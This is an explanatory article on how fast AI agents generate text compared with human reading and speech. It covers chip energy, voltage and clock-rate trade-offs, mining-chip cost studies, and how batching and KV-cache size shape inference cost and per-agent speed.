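# How fast will AI agents run? Energy, cost and serial speed in AI inference

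## Measuring an agent's speed against human thought

An AI agent is a large language model that works through a task in many steps. It writes text, some of which runs tools such as a web browser or a compiler, then reads the results and writes more. Its speed depends partly on the model and partly on the operator, who can run the same model quickly at a high price or slowly at a low one. The speed that cost-conscious operators choose affects how much agents get done and whether a person can watch one closely enough to stop a bad action in time.

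OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra at a range of speeds, each with its own price. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, measured the model at 54 tokens per second, where a token is about three quarters of an English word. The Ultrafast mode runs at up to 8 times the standard speed, or a little over 400 tokens per second, according to Harris (2026) in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, runs at up to 750 tokens per second on chips from the manufacturer Cerebras, which is 14 times its standard speed, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). Anthropic offers up to 2.5 times the standard speed for some of its Claude models, with the same intelligence and capabilities, according to its *Fast mode*.

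The human side of the comparison is no firmer, because nobody can count the tokens in a thought.

### Tokens, serial speed and throughput

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token, but the ratio varies between models. Anthropic estimates that Claude Opus 4.7 splits the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as earlier Claude models did (cited in Willison 2026, *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*). At 50 tokens per second, one model might therefore write 38 words per second and another only 28.

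The model writes its tokens in sequence. One run of its calculations, a forward pass, takes in everything written so far and yields a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and the next pass begins. The hundredth token depends on the ninety-ninth, so a second computer can't make an early start on it. (Some decoding methods guess several tokens ahead and check the guesses in one pass, which loosens this limit without removing it.)

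How fast an agent thinks depends on its serial speed, the number of tokens per second that a single agent generates. Throughput is the number that a chip or data centre generates per second across all users. If a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and produces one token for each of 100 agents, each agent gets 50 tokens per second and throughput is 5,000. Adding a second identical machine with another 100 agents doubles throughput, but each agent still gets 50 tokens per second. A high throughput figure may therefore just mean that many agents are running at an ordinary speed.

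### Two senses of "cost-optimal"

An operator who wants to spend as little as possible still has to decide what counts as spending. In the narrow sense, the cost-optimal speed is the one with the lowest cost per token. In the wide sense it is the speed with the lowest total cost, once the operator has also put a price on waiting. If a job takes N tokens, c(s) is the cost per token at serial speed s, and each second of delay costs w, then:

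total cost = N × c(s) + w × N / s

When w is zero, the waiting term drops out, so both senses give the same speed. The higher w is, the stronger the case for a fast setting in the wide sense.

At 50 tokens per second and $50 per million tokens, a job of 10,000 tokens takes 200 seconds and costs 50 cents. If a faster setting runs at 125 tokens per second and costs twice as much per token, the same job takes 80 seconds and costs a dollar. The extra 50 cents saves two minutes, which is worth it if waiting costs more than $15 an hour. An idle programmer easily costs more than that. If the job runs overnight and nobody needs it before morning, the faster setting isn't worth the extra money.

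Anthropic draws the line in about the same place in its advice to customers. It recommends fast mode for rapid iteration and live debugging, and standard speed when cost matters more than delay. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* reports that the company also steers customers towards standard speed for longer autonomous runs and batch work. This is some evidence against very fast agents, since long autonomous runs are much of what separates an agent from a chatbot. But w need not be anybody's wage. One use OpenAI proposes for Ultrafast is responding to the failure of a critical system, where the outage continues while the agent reads the logs.

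### How fast people speak, read and choose

Speech is the natural measure for the speed of thinking in words. Audiobook narrators speak at 140 to 180 words per minute, according to Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis, *How many words do we read per minute?* Silent reading is faster. Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English at an average of 238 words per minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction, below the 300 usually given in older literature. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words per minute. Brysbaert also cites an earlier review that found it impossible to read faster than 1,000 words per minute without severe loss of understanding.

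Language comprehension, rather than the eyes, may limit how fast people read. *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that listeners can still follow recordings at up to 275 words per minute, which is close to normal reading speed, so reading and listening may share this limit.

If a token is three quarters of a word, dividing words per minute by 45 gives tokens per second. The last two columns of the table below show how many times faster an agent writes than a person does each activity.

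| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per second | Agent at 50 tokens/s | Agent at 300 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrating an audiobook (middle of range) | 160 | 3.6 | 14× | 84× |
| Reading aloud | 183 | 4.1 | 12× | 74× |
| Reading non-fiction silently | 238 | 5.3 | 9.5× | 57× |
| Reading fiction silently | 260 | 5.8 | 8.7× | 52× |
| Reading non-fiction silently (top of usual range) | 300 | 6.7 | 7.5× | 45× |

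The two agents write 2,250 and 13,500 words per minute. Even the slower one writes far faster than the speed at which a reader's comprehension drops sharply, so nobody can read everything it writes as it writes it.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give reasons to doubt that people think far faster than they talk. They expressed human behaviour in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. An advanced typist at 120 words per minute strikes ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. To exclude finger movement from the measurement, they used blindfolded speedcubing, in which a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so memorising one means taking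 in 65 bits. A record holder did that in roughly 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and the rate for professional players of the video game StarCraft is 10.

By the same count, a four-character token carries about 4 bits, so 10 bits per second is 2.5 tokens per second. The agents therefore run at 20 and 120 times the human rate, slightly higher than the multiples for speech. The estimate also covers tasks that involve no words, where people's rates are close to the typist's.

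The estimates vary more than the headline number suggests. The same survey lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and speech across 17 languages at 39, but listening to English at 13. Speaking rates don't differ threefold between studies, so much of the gap must come from how the researchers counted bits. Counting bits in the way that yields the higher human rates would also raise the rate for an agent's text, so it is safer to compare the two speeds in words.

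According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), the rate covers only the uncertainty a person removes about the outcome of the task, so it includes which key a person presses but not how hard. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then chooses one of thirty legal moves conveys about 5 bits, or less than a hundredth of a bit per second, which is not a reasonable measure of how fast the player was thinking.

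### Why clock rates mislead

Some arguments about AI use a far larger multiple, which mistakes a chip's clock speed for its thinking speed. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, has a clock that ticks about a billion times per second, while synapses in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times per second. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that machines think at least ten million times faster than people. Ege Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* shows the error by calculating how long a chip needs for one token.

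A chip does almost nothing useful in a single tick. On Nvidia's A100 GPU, an access to the nearest cache takes about 30 ticks, and an access to the next one takes 200 to 350. With other delays included, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation in a language model, takes about 4.5 microseconds. A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A typical model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must happen in order. At 100 microseconds each, those 200 steps take 20 milliseconds per token, which gives 50 tokens per second. Each token therefore takes about 28 million ticks at the A100's top clock rate. The brain's half of the ratio has the same problem, because the interval between two firings of a neuron isn't the time a thought takes.

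Erdil wrote when Nvidia's H100 was its newest AI chip, and offered the 20 milliseconds as the reason why nobody was selling much faster output. Ultrafast has since made that part of the post outdated. The 20 milliseconds assumes that each multiplication takes 100 microseconds, which is the time for one that uses the chip efficiently. At the 4.5-microsecond minimum, 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds, allowing over 1,000 tokens per second with most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. No single A100 could run a large model that fast, because it would also have to read all the model's weights from memory in that time. Still, 50 tokens per second looks like the point beyond which speed starts to cost extra, rather than a hard limit.

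Erdil also drew a stronger conclusion, that models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. The argument starts from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations per second. A forward pass takes 10^11 to 10^12, so hardware with the brain's capacity could run a language model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. The brain estimate is very rough. Even if it is right, it measures how much computation the brain does, and people still speak at fewer than 4 tokens per second. The figures do suggest that a person uses hundreds or thousands of times more computation per word than those models did, but that is a claim about the quality of the words and does not change the gap in speed.

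### A token is not a thought

The amount of thinking per token differs even between models. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as Claude Opus 5 on an index of coding tasks while using one fifth as many tokens. It used a third as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model. Astra writes 54 tokens per second, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists 52.8 for Opus 5. At those speeds, Astra would finish its writing in about a fifth of the time Opus 5 needs. Differences in how the two models split text into tokens can explain only a little of the gap in token counts, if they are similar in size to the factor of 1.35 between Claude models.

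Many of an agent's tokens also never reach the reader. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and OpenAI counts these hidden tokens as output. If nine in ten tokens are reasoning, an agent running at 50 tokens per second averages 5 tokens of answer per second, roughly as fast as a person reads. Comparing all of an agent's tokens with human speech therefore overstates the agent's relative speed, because it counts the agent's reasoning but not the person's silent thinking.

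So a speed multiple should be given with the measure it uses. A token-based multiple divides the agent's serial speed by a human rate, such as silent reading at 5.3 tokens per second. A task-based multiple divides the time a person needs for a job by the time the agent needs for the same job. Artificial Analysis calculates the agent's time by dividing output tokens by output speed, but a real job also includes the time its tools take.

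If a job takes a person an hour and an agent 30,000 tokens, the agent finishes in 10 minutes at 50 tokens per second, 6 times as fast as the person, and in 100 seconds at 300 tokens per second, 36 times as fast. A wordier model that needs 150,000 tokens would take 50 minutes at the lower speed, only 1.2 times as fast as the person, although a comparison of tokens per second would give it the same advantage as the first agent. If the job also includes five minutes of running tests, which faster writing can't shorten, the 30,000-token agent takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds at 300 tokens per second and is only 9 times as fast as the person.

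## Why slower chips use less energy per operation

Running a chip faster increases the energy it uses per calculation as well as per second. Operators who pay for electricity therefore have a reason to run agents slowly, and how strong that reason is depends on how transistors switch. The number of agents sharing a chip and the time it takes to read the model's weights from memory often affect an agent's serial speed more than clock rate does.

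### Energy, voltage and clock rate

A chip represents each 0 or 1 as a low or high voltage on a piece of wiring. The wiring acts as a capacitor, which stores electric charge. *Low-Power Processor Design* (Gonzalez, 1997) traces where the energy goes in CMOS, the type of circuit in nearly all processors. To turn a 0 into a 1, a transistor connects the wiring to a power supply at voltage V, and charge flows in until the wiring is also at V. If the wiring's capacitance is C, the charge is CV and the supply delivers CV² of energy. The transistor turns half of this energy into heat, and the wiring stores the other half. When the 1 changes back to a 0, a second transistor drains the charge and the stored energy also becomes heat. Each change therefore wastes ½CV², so halving the voltage cuts the waste by three quarters.

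The clock rate doesn't appear in this formula, so a slower clock saves energy only because it permits a lower voltage. If an operator halves the clock rate but keeps the voltage the same, the chip draws half the power for twice as long, and each operation uses as much energy as before.

The reason is that signals need time to get through the circuit. Between one tick and the next, they must pass through a chain of logic gates, equivalent to about 30 of the simplest gates in a microprocessor of the 1990s, according to Gonzalez, Gordon and Horowitz (1997), in *Supply and Threshold Voltage Scaling for Low Power CMOS*. Each gate has to charge or drain the wiring in front of the next one, which takes a time equal to the charge divided by the current. The charge grows in proportion to V. The current grows faster, because a transistor barely conducts until the voltage passes a threshold, Vt, at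 which it switches on. A standard approximation is:

delay ∝ V / (V − Vt)^a

The exponent a lies between 1 and 2, and was about 1.3 to 1.5 for advanced transistors in 1997. Raising V shortens the delay, so the clock can run faster. As V falls towards Vt, the denominator approaches zero and the delay rises sharply.

If V is far above Vt and a is close to 2, the delay is roughly proportional to 1/V. The clock rate then rises in proportion to the voltage, and the energy per operation rises with the square of the clock rate. Power, which is energy per operation times operations per second, rises with the cube of the clock rate, so doubling the clock rate would take eight times the power.

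Real chips save less energy by slowing down than this square law predicts. When Gonzalez and colleagues simulated a manufacturing process then about to enter use, halving the speed of the gates cut the energy per operation by a factor of 1.7 rather than 4.

The trade-off between speed and energy applies within one generation of transistors, since a newer generation can be faster and also use less energy per operation. Under ideal scaling, according to Gonzalez, shrinking transistors to 70% of their length cuts the delay to 70% and the energy per operation to about a third of their previous values. Most of that energy saving comes from lower voltage, but *Near-Threshold Computing* (Dreslinski, Wieckowski and colleagues) reported that supply voltages had hardly fallen since the 65-nanometre generation of the mid-2000s.

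### The energy-delay product

To compare a fast chip that uses more energy with a slower one that uses less, engineers need a measure that accounts for both speed and energy. Power is a poor choice because halving the clock rate halves it. Energy per operation favours the design that runs at the lowest voltage, however slow that makes it. *Energy dissipation in general purpose microprocessors* (Gonzalez and Horowitz, 1996) instead used the energy-delay product, which is the energy per operation multiplied by the time the operation takes. A design that needs 2 units of energy and 3 units of time per operation scores 6, the same as one that needs 3 units of energy and 2 of time.

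The delay formula shows which voltage gives the lowest product. Energy is proportional to V², so the product is proportional to V³ / (V − Vt)^a. A 1% rise in V increases the numerator by 3% and the denominator by a × V / (V − Vt) percent. At the minimum these two effects cancel:

3 = a × V / (V − Vt), so V = 3Vt / (3 − a)

The best voltage is three times the threshold when a = 2 and twice the threshold when a = 1.5. The calculation leaves out leakage, the current that flows through transistors when they are off.

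*ET^2*, by Martin, Nyströem and Penzes, proposes scoring designs by energy multiplied by the square of the delay. When delay is proportional to 1/V, this score is the same at every voltage, so it reflects the quality of the design rather than the voltage chosen. A design with a lower score than another can be run at a voltage where it matches the other's speed and uses less energy.

The table below applies the formulas to a chip with a threshold of 0.3 volts and a = 1.5, counting only switching energy. All values are relative to the same chip at 1 volt.

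| Voltage | Speed | Energy per operation | Energy × delay | Energy × delay² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 V | 1.21 | 1.44 | 1.19 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 V | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 V | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| 0.6 V | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 1.65 |
| 0.45 V | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 4.17 |
| 0.35 V | 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.25 | 41 |

The energy-delay product is lowest at 0.6 volts, where the chip runs at about half speed and uses about a third of the energy. Squaring the delay moves the best setting up to 1.2 volts, where the chip runs 2.6 times as fast as at 0.6 volts. Physics doesn't determine which measure to use. Using the plain product amounts to deciding that 1% more speed is worth 1% more energy, and squaring the delay amounts to deciding that it is worth 2% more.

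The plain energy-delay product is also fairly flat around its minimum. In Gonzalez's simulations, it stayed within a factor of two of that minimum at supply voltages from 1.5 to 6 times the threshold voltage. An operator who wants to keep the product low can therefore choose from a wide range of speeds without losing much.

### Near-threshold computing and leakage

Dreslinski and colleagues argued for running chips at 0.4 to 0.5 volts, at or just above the threshold voltage, instead of the usual 1.1. They estimated that this would use about ten times less energy per operation, at about a tenth of the speed. Two experimental processors came close. At near-threshold voltage, Subliminal used 6.6 times less energy per instruction and ran 11.4 times slower, while Phoenix used 9.8 times less and ran 9.1 times slower. Both chips were very slow to begin with, at 20.5 and 9.13 megahertz, so they are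 weak evidence for how much energy a gigahertz processor would save.

A review from Intel Labs, *Near-Threshold Voltage Design Techniques for Heterogenous Manycore System-on-Chips* (2020), reports energy efficiency gains of 3.3 to 9 times on four test chips. A Pentium-class processor, the chip closest to an ordinary computer, was 4.7 times as efficient at 0.45 volts as at 1.2 volts. The voltage-squared rule alone predicts a factor of 7.1.

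Leakage probably accounts for much of the shortfall. A transistor that is off still leaks a little current, whether or not the chip is doing anything, so the leakage energy per operation is the leakage power multiplied by the time the operation takes. In the older technology that Gonzalez examined, leakage current was 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than switching current and mattered only in circuits that were idle 99.99% of the time. Later transistors leak more, partly because their threshold voltages are lower. As the supply voltage drops further below the threshold, the delay grows exponentially and leakage energy grows almost as fast, until the extra leakage energy outweighs the saving in switching energy.

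As a result, each chip has a voltage at which it uses the least energy per operation, typically 0.25 to 0.35 volts according to Dreslinski and colleagues. Lowering the voltage to that point from the near-threshold range only halves the energy per operation again, and it makes the chip 50 to 100 times slower. One of Intel's four chips, a microcontroller for wireless sensors, ran at 297 megahertz at 1 volt. At its most efficient speed, 3.5 megahertz, it was 4.8 times as efficient but 85 times slower. Such a slow chip suits a sensor powered by a small solar cell, but few other machines.

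Low voltage also makes chips unreliable. Transistors on the same chip differ slightly in their thresholds, and those differences matter more as V approaches Vt. Dreslinski and colleagues put the total uncertainty in speed, including the effects of temperature and supply fluctuations, at a factor of 20 near the threshold, compared with 1.5 at normal voltage. The failure rate of on-chip memory cells rises from about one in ten million to about 4%. Designers can use larger cells or give memory its own, higher voltage, as Intel did in the Pentium-class chip, but both remedies reduce the energy saving.

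More chips can make up for lost throughput. Dreslinski and colleagues discuss a design with tens to hundreds of slow cores, which together recover a factor of 10 to 50 in performance when the work divides into many independent parts. Running a thousand agents on unrelated tasks is work of this kind. But a single agent generates its tokens in sequence, so it stays slow unless several cores can share the calculations for one token.

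### The cheapest clock rate

The cost of each operation includes a share of the chip's purchase price as well as electricity. A chip running at a tenth of the speed does a tenth as many operations over the same lifetime, so the share of the purchase price per operation is ten times as high.

A small model illustrates the balance. Let f be the clock rate, with one operation per tick, and h the standing cost per second. Each operation then bears h/f of standing cost. Suppose energy follows the square law and costs k × f² per operation. Then:

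cost per operation = h/f + k × f²

The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, which means h/f² = 2kf, or f³ = h/(2k). At that clock rate, energy costs half as much as the standing cost, or a third of the total. If the energy price doubles, the best clock rate falls by a factor of the cube root of 2, or about 21%. If chips become twice as expensive, it rises by 26%. Operators with costly chips and cheap power should therefore run their chips fast, though even large changes in either price change the best clock rate only a little.

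In the model, running at twice the cheapest rate raises the total cost per operation by 67%, and running at half that rate raises it by 42%. An operator who puts even a modest value on time could accept the extra cost of running faster.

Bitcoin mining is a useful test with realistic costs because miners care only about throughput. A mining chip makes endless independent guesses at a mathematical puzzle, each called a hash, and nobody waits for any particular one. *ASIC Clouds* (Magaki, Khazraee and colleagues, 2016) designed such a chip, simulated thousands of possible servers around it and calculated each one's lifetime cost, including the building, cooling and interest. The table compares the designs with the lowest energy use, the lowest total cost and the lowest hardware cost. Costs are in dollars per billion hashes per second.

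| | Least energy | Lowest total cost | Cheapest hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | 0.40 V | 0.49 V | 0.62 V |
| Clock rate | 70 MHz | 202 MHz | 465 MHz |
| Watts per billion hashes/s | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Hardware cost | $2.49 | $1.08 | $0.83 |
| Total cost | $4.24 | $3.22 | $4.06 |

The design with the lowest total cost runs at about a quarter of the chip's speed at its normal voltage of 1 volt, which is 830 megahertz. It is nearly three times as fast as the most energy-efficient design, whose chips are so slow that the cost of the extra silicon cancels the saving on power. Running faster also adds less to the total cost than in the simple model. The design with the cheapest hardware runs 2.3 times as fast as the one with the lowest total cost, and its total cost is 26% higher.

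Running chips more slowly to reduce power saves more than electricity. In the model, the data centre's capital cost and interest are also proportional to watts, because the data centre has to deliver power to the chips and remove their heat. Electricity is only 13.7% of the total cost in the cheapest design, but all three together make up 63%.

Energy's 63% share of the total cost in the detailed model is about twice the one third given by the simple formula, because energy no longer rises with the square of the clock rate near the threshold voltage. There, a small change in voltage changes the clock rate a lot but the energy only a little. Across the three designs, energy per hash rises with roughly the 0.4 power of the clock rate f. If energy is proportional to f^n, the same calculation puts energy's share of the lowest total cost at 1/(n + 1), which is 71% for n = 0.4 and reasonably close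 to 63%.

The best clock rate is also more sensitive to the cost of power when n is small. Doubling the electricity price alone would raise the cost of a watt by only 22%, because most of that cost is for buildings and equipment. This would lower the best clock rate by about 13% with n = 0.4, or 6% under the square law.

If an agent's speed fell in proportion to the clock rate, running the chip at a quarter of its full clock rate would slow the agent from 50 tokens per second to about 12, which is still more than three times as fast as an audiobook narrator speaks. Energy costs like those Bitcoin miners face would therefore not slow such an agent to the speed of human speech.

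Language models also depend heavily on memory, which Bitcoin chips hardly use. Magaki and colleagues repeated the exercise for Litecoin, a currency whose puzzle requires constant access to on-chip memory, and considered the result more representative of memory-heavy chips. The Litecoin design that is cheapest overall runs at 615 megahertz, which is 72% of the rate of the design with the cheapest hardware, compared with 43% for Bitcoin. Memory takes up a lot of silicon and uses relatively little power, so there is less to gain from running it slowly.

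### Where the simple formula fails

The formula assumes that voltage can rise and fall with the clock rate without limit. Commercial chips usually stop at about 70% of their normal voltage, according to Dreslinski and colleagues, because going lower would threaten reliability and performance. At that floor, switching energy is about half its normal value. If an operator slows the clock further, leakage raises the energy per operation, and the standing cost per operation keeps rising.

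Heat limits how high the voltage can go. At 1 volt, the Bitcoin chip of Magaki and colleagues would give off 2 watts per square millimetre, so a server could hold only a little silicon before the hottest part of a chip passed the 90°C limit. Fans, heat sinks and power equipment would then dominate the cost, which is why even the design with the cheapest hardware runs at 0.62 volts. The standing cost h therefore rises with chip speed, because faster chips need more equipment around them.

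Lowering a chip's voltage can also require more power converters. A chip that draws the same power at half the voltage needs twice the current, and Magaki and colleagues assume one converter for every 30 amps. Connecting chips in series, so that each takes a share of a higher voltage, avoids these converters and cuts the total cost of the cheapest Bitcoin design from $3.22 to $2.75. WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Unveils BonanzaMine, A Bitcoin Accelerator ASIC* (2022) describes an Intel mining system built this way, which divides 8.875 volts among 25 groups of chips, leaving 0.355 volts for each. A low voltage doesn't always mean a slow clock, since these chips run at 1.35 to 1.6 gigahertz, far faster than the test processors at similar voltages.

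The amount of power available can matter more than its price. Suppose a data centre has a fixed power supply. Under the square law, halving the clock rate quarters the energy per operation, so the same supply supports four times as many operations per second. This takes eight times as many chips, since each now does half as much. An operator with spare chips but no spare power should therefore run the chips slower than the electricity price alone would justify. If there is spare power but too few chips, it makes sense to run them as fast as the cooling allows.

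For language models, the most serious problem is memory. Suppose the arithmetic for one token takes 10 milliseconds, reading the weights takes 20, and the chip does both at once, so the token takes 20 milliseconds. Neither doubling nor halving the clock rate of the arithmetic units changes that time, since even at half the rate the arithmetic takes only 20 milliseconds. In this case the cheapest clock rate is the one at which the arithmetic just keeps up with the memory, regardless of the value f³ = h/(2k) gives.

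Magaki and colleagues found the same pattern in a chip for converting video. The number of memory chips determined its output, and the voltage of the logic mattered only because it had to be high enough to do the necessary calculation in the space available. Lowering the voltage of the arithmetic units also does not reduce the energy the memory uses, so only measurements on working language models can show how much energy a slower agent saves.

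### Reversible computing and the brain

Ordinary circuits waste ½CV² per change because they connect the wiring to the full supply voltage all at once. Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually. Spreading the same charge over twice the time halves the current. Heating power in a resistance is proportional to the square of the current, so it falls to a quarter, and because the heating lasts twice as long, the total loss halves. The circuit can also recover the stored energy instead of losing it as heat. Gonzalez gives the loss as CV² × T/τ, where T is the gate's own delay and τ is the time over which the circuit charges it. The energy lost per operation is therefore proportional to speed, and the energy-delay product is the same at every speed.

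Gonzalez notes that with 1990s transistors, adiabatic circuits needed more energy than normal ones at any given speed. So they became attractive only at speeds too low for normal circuits to reach by lowering the voltage or shrinking the transistors.

Reversible computing extends the idea to the logic itself. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at room temperature. A computer that never erases anything, and so could run every step backwards, avoids this minimum. In practice, processors use far more energy than the minimum. At near-threshold voltage, the Subliminal processor used about 5 picojoules per instruction, more than a billion times Landauer's minimum for one bit, although an instruction erases many bits.

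If energy loss is proportional to speed, the cost formula becomes h/f + k × f. This relation matters to the economist Robin Hanson's forecasts about simulated minds. Energy then makes up half of the total cost at the cheapest clock rate, and doubling the price of energy lowers that rate by 29%. As long as hardware costs money, even a working reversible computer would therefore run well above the speed that uses the least energy per operation.

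The human brain is the usual example of slow, efficient computing. It runs on about 20 watts, with tens of billions of neurons working in parallel. A neuron's signal swings by about 0.1 volts, less than a third of the voltage in Intel's mining chip, and most neurons are silent most of the time. The brain also stores what it has learned in the connections that do the computing, so it doesn't have to fetch weights from a separate memory. If Erdil's rough estimate of 10^15 operations per second is right, the brain uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, does about as many low-precision operations per second on 700 watts, so it uses about 35 times as much energy per operation.

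Slowing a chip to the pace of neurons would not close that gap, because chips leak current. Intel's microcontroller was most efficient at 3.5 megahertz, 35,000 times the rate of a neuron that fires 100 times per second. At a neuron's pace, the microcontroller would lose nearly all of its energy to leakage.

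## Batching many agents on one model

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory, and it can use each weight for many agents before fetching the next. The batch size, the number of agents sharing a forward pass, therefore affects both the cost of a token and how long an agent waits for it. With short texts, batching can cut the cost by a factor of hundreds without slowing any agent down. Agents with long histories may save much less, because the chip must also read separate data for each one.

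### What a chip does in one forward pass

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. In each layer, the chip loads a grid of weights from memory, multiplies it by the list of numbers that represents the latest token, and sends the result to the next layer. Each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token. The chip loads weights and calculates at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a pass through the model takes.

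Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives two formulas for a model on a single chip. Let p be the number of bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, C the number of operations per second and b the batch size:

time per forward pass = max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

chip-seconds per token = max(pN / (bB), 2N / C)

Reading the weights takes time pN/B regardless of how many agents share the pass, while the arithmetic takes 2Nb/C, which grows with each added agent. Dividing the pass's total time by the b tokens it produces gives the chip-seconds per token, and multiplying by the chip's rental price gives the cost per token.

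Suppose a model with 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each runs on an H100. The chip reads 3.3 terabytes per second, performs 10^15 operations per second and costs $2 an hour in Erdil's analysis. Reading the 16 gigabytes of weights for each token takes 4.85 milliseconds, so a single agent gets 206 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token takes only 16 microseconds, which leaves the arithmetic units idle 99.7% of the time. At that speed, a million tokens cost about $2.70.

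### The critical batch size

A second agent adds another 16 microseconds of arithmetic, which the chip can do while it is still reading weights. Both agents get 206 tokens per second, and the cost per token halves. Further agents are just as cheap to add until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading:

pN / B = 2Nb / C, so b* = pC / (2B)

Model size cancels out. For the H100, the critical batch size b* is 2 × 10^15 / (2 × 3.3 × 10^12), or about 303. The table shows what happens below and above b*.

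| Agents in the batch | Time per forward pass | Tokens/s per agent | Throughput (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 206 | $2.69 |
| 10 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 2,060 | $0.27 |
| 100 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 20,600 | $0.027 |
| 303 | 4.85 ms | 206 | 62,500 | $0.009 |
| 606 | 9.7 ms | 103 | 62,500 | $0.009 |
| 1,212 | 19.4 ms | 52 | 62,500 | $0.009 |

Beyond 303 agents, the arithmetic units are always busy. Each additional agent lengthens the pass by 16 microseconds for everyone, and the cost per token stops falling. Erdil concludes that an operator with more requests than b* should start another copy of the model on another chip. An operator with fewer should batch them all, since a smaller batch costs more per token and is no faster. In this idealised case, the cheapest setting is also the fastest.

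The critical batch size varies little between chips. An online textbook chapter, How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, calculates 240 for Google's TPU v5e. Storing the weights in 8 bits while still doing 16-bit arithmetic halves that to 120, because the chip reads them in half the time. Doing the arithmetic in 8 bits as well doubles its speed and brings the figure back to 240. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, puts the ratio at around 300 for most GPUs in a blackboard lecture, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*. It has stayed fairly stable from Nvidia's A100 to its B100, because arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth have grown together.

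Real chips fall short of these ideals. Erdil assumes that an H100 sustains 70% of its rated arithmetic and 75% of its rated bandwidth, which would reduce the speed in the example to about 155 tokens per second and raise the lowest cost to 1.3 cents. This is still far below the 20 cents per million tokens that Erdil cites as a 2024 price for Llama 3 8B, a Meta model of this size. The comparison is loose because the provider sold it at about 400 tokens per second, which takes several chips. The formulas also leave out the large cost of the agent's memory of its own text.

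### The KV cache

To choose the next token, a model compares the latest token with every earlier one, a step called attention. This step uses two sets of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each layer. Software saves these in the KV cache so that the chip doesn't have to recalculate them. The chip must normally read the whole cache for every new token.

Batching doesn't spread this cost. All the agents use the same weights, but each has its own history. If K is the size of one agent's KV cache in bytes, the textbook's formula for the time becomes:

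time per forward pass = bK / B + max(pN / B, 2Nb / C)

How To Scale Your Model applies it to Llama 2 13B, an older Meta model, on eight TPU v5e chips. With 8,192 tokens of context, each request's KV cache takes up 6.7 gigabytes, about a quarter as much as the weights. Going from 1 request to 16, which fills the chips' memory, raises total throughput from 201 to 788 tokens per second but slows each request from 201 to 49. Even if 240 requests could fit, total throughput would reach only 964 tokens per second, and each request would get 4. Later Llama models share keys and values between parts of the attention calculation, which shrinks the cache. With a cache one fifth the size, 64 requests would fit and each would get 59 tokens per second.

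Agents have much longer contexts than that. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. The median model call started with about 119,000 tokens of cached history. The next table compares an agent running alone on an H100 with one sharing an H100 whose 80 gigabytes of memory are full. It uses the layout of Llama 3 8B, whose KV cache takes 131 kilobytes per token.

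| Context per agent (tokens) | KV cache per agent | Agents that fit | Tokens/s per agent, alone | Tokens/s per agent, full | Cost per million, alone | Cost per million, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.13 GB | 488 | 205 | 37 | $2.72 | $0.03 |
| 8,000 | 1.05 GB | 61 | 194 | 41 | $2.87 | $0.22 |
| 119,000 | 15.6 GB | 4 | 104 | 42 | $5.32 | $3.30 |

Filling the chip with agents cuts the cost per token by a factor of 88 when each agent has 1,000 tokens of context, but only by a factor of 1.6 at 119,000 tokens, because each agent's history is then nearly as large as the model. At the longer context, an operator could run a lone agent 2.5 times as fast for 61% more per token. So for a small model with ordinary attention, a long context raises the cost of every token but lowers the relative cost of extra speed.

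The speeds on a full chip are all close to 40 tokens per second because reading the H100's entire memory once takes 24 milliseconds, which allows 41 passes per second. Running more slowly would save nothing, since the chip would only gain time to reread the same data. Pope told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a full read takes around 20 milliseconds for many generations of memory, and about 15 for Nvidia's Rubin chips. These read times correspond to roughly 40 to 70 tokens per second, or 8 to 13 times human reading speed.

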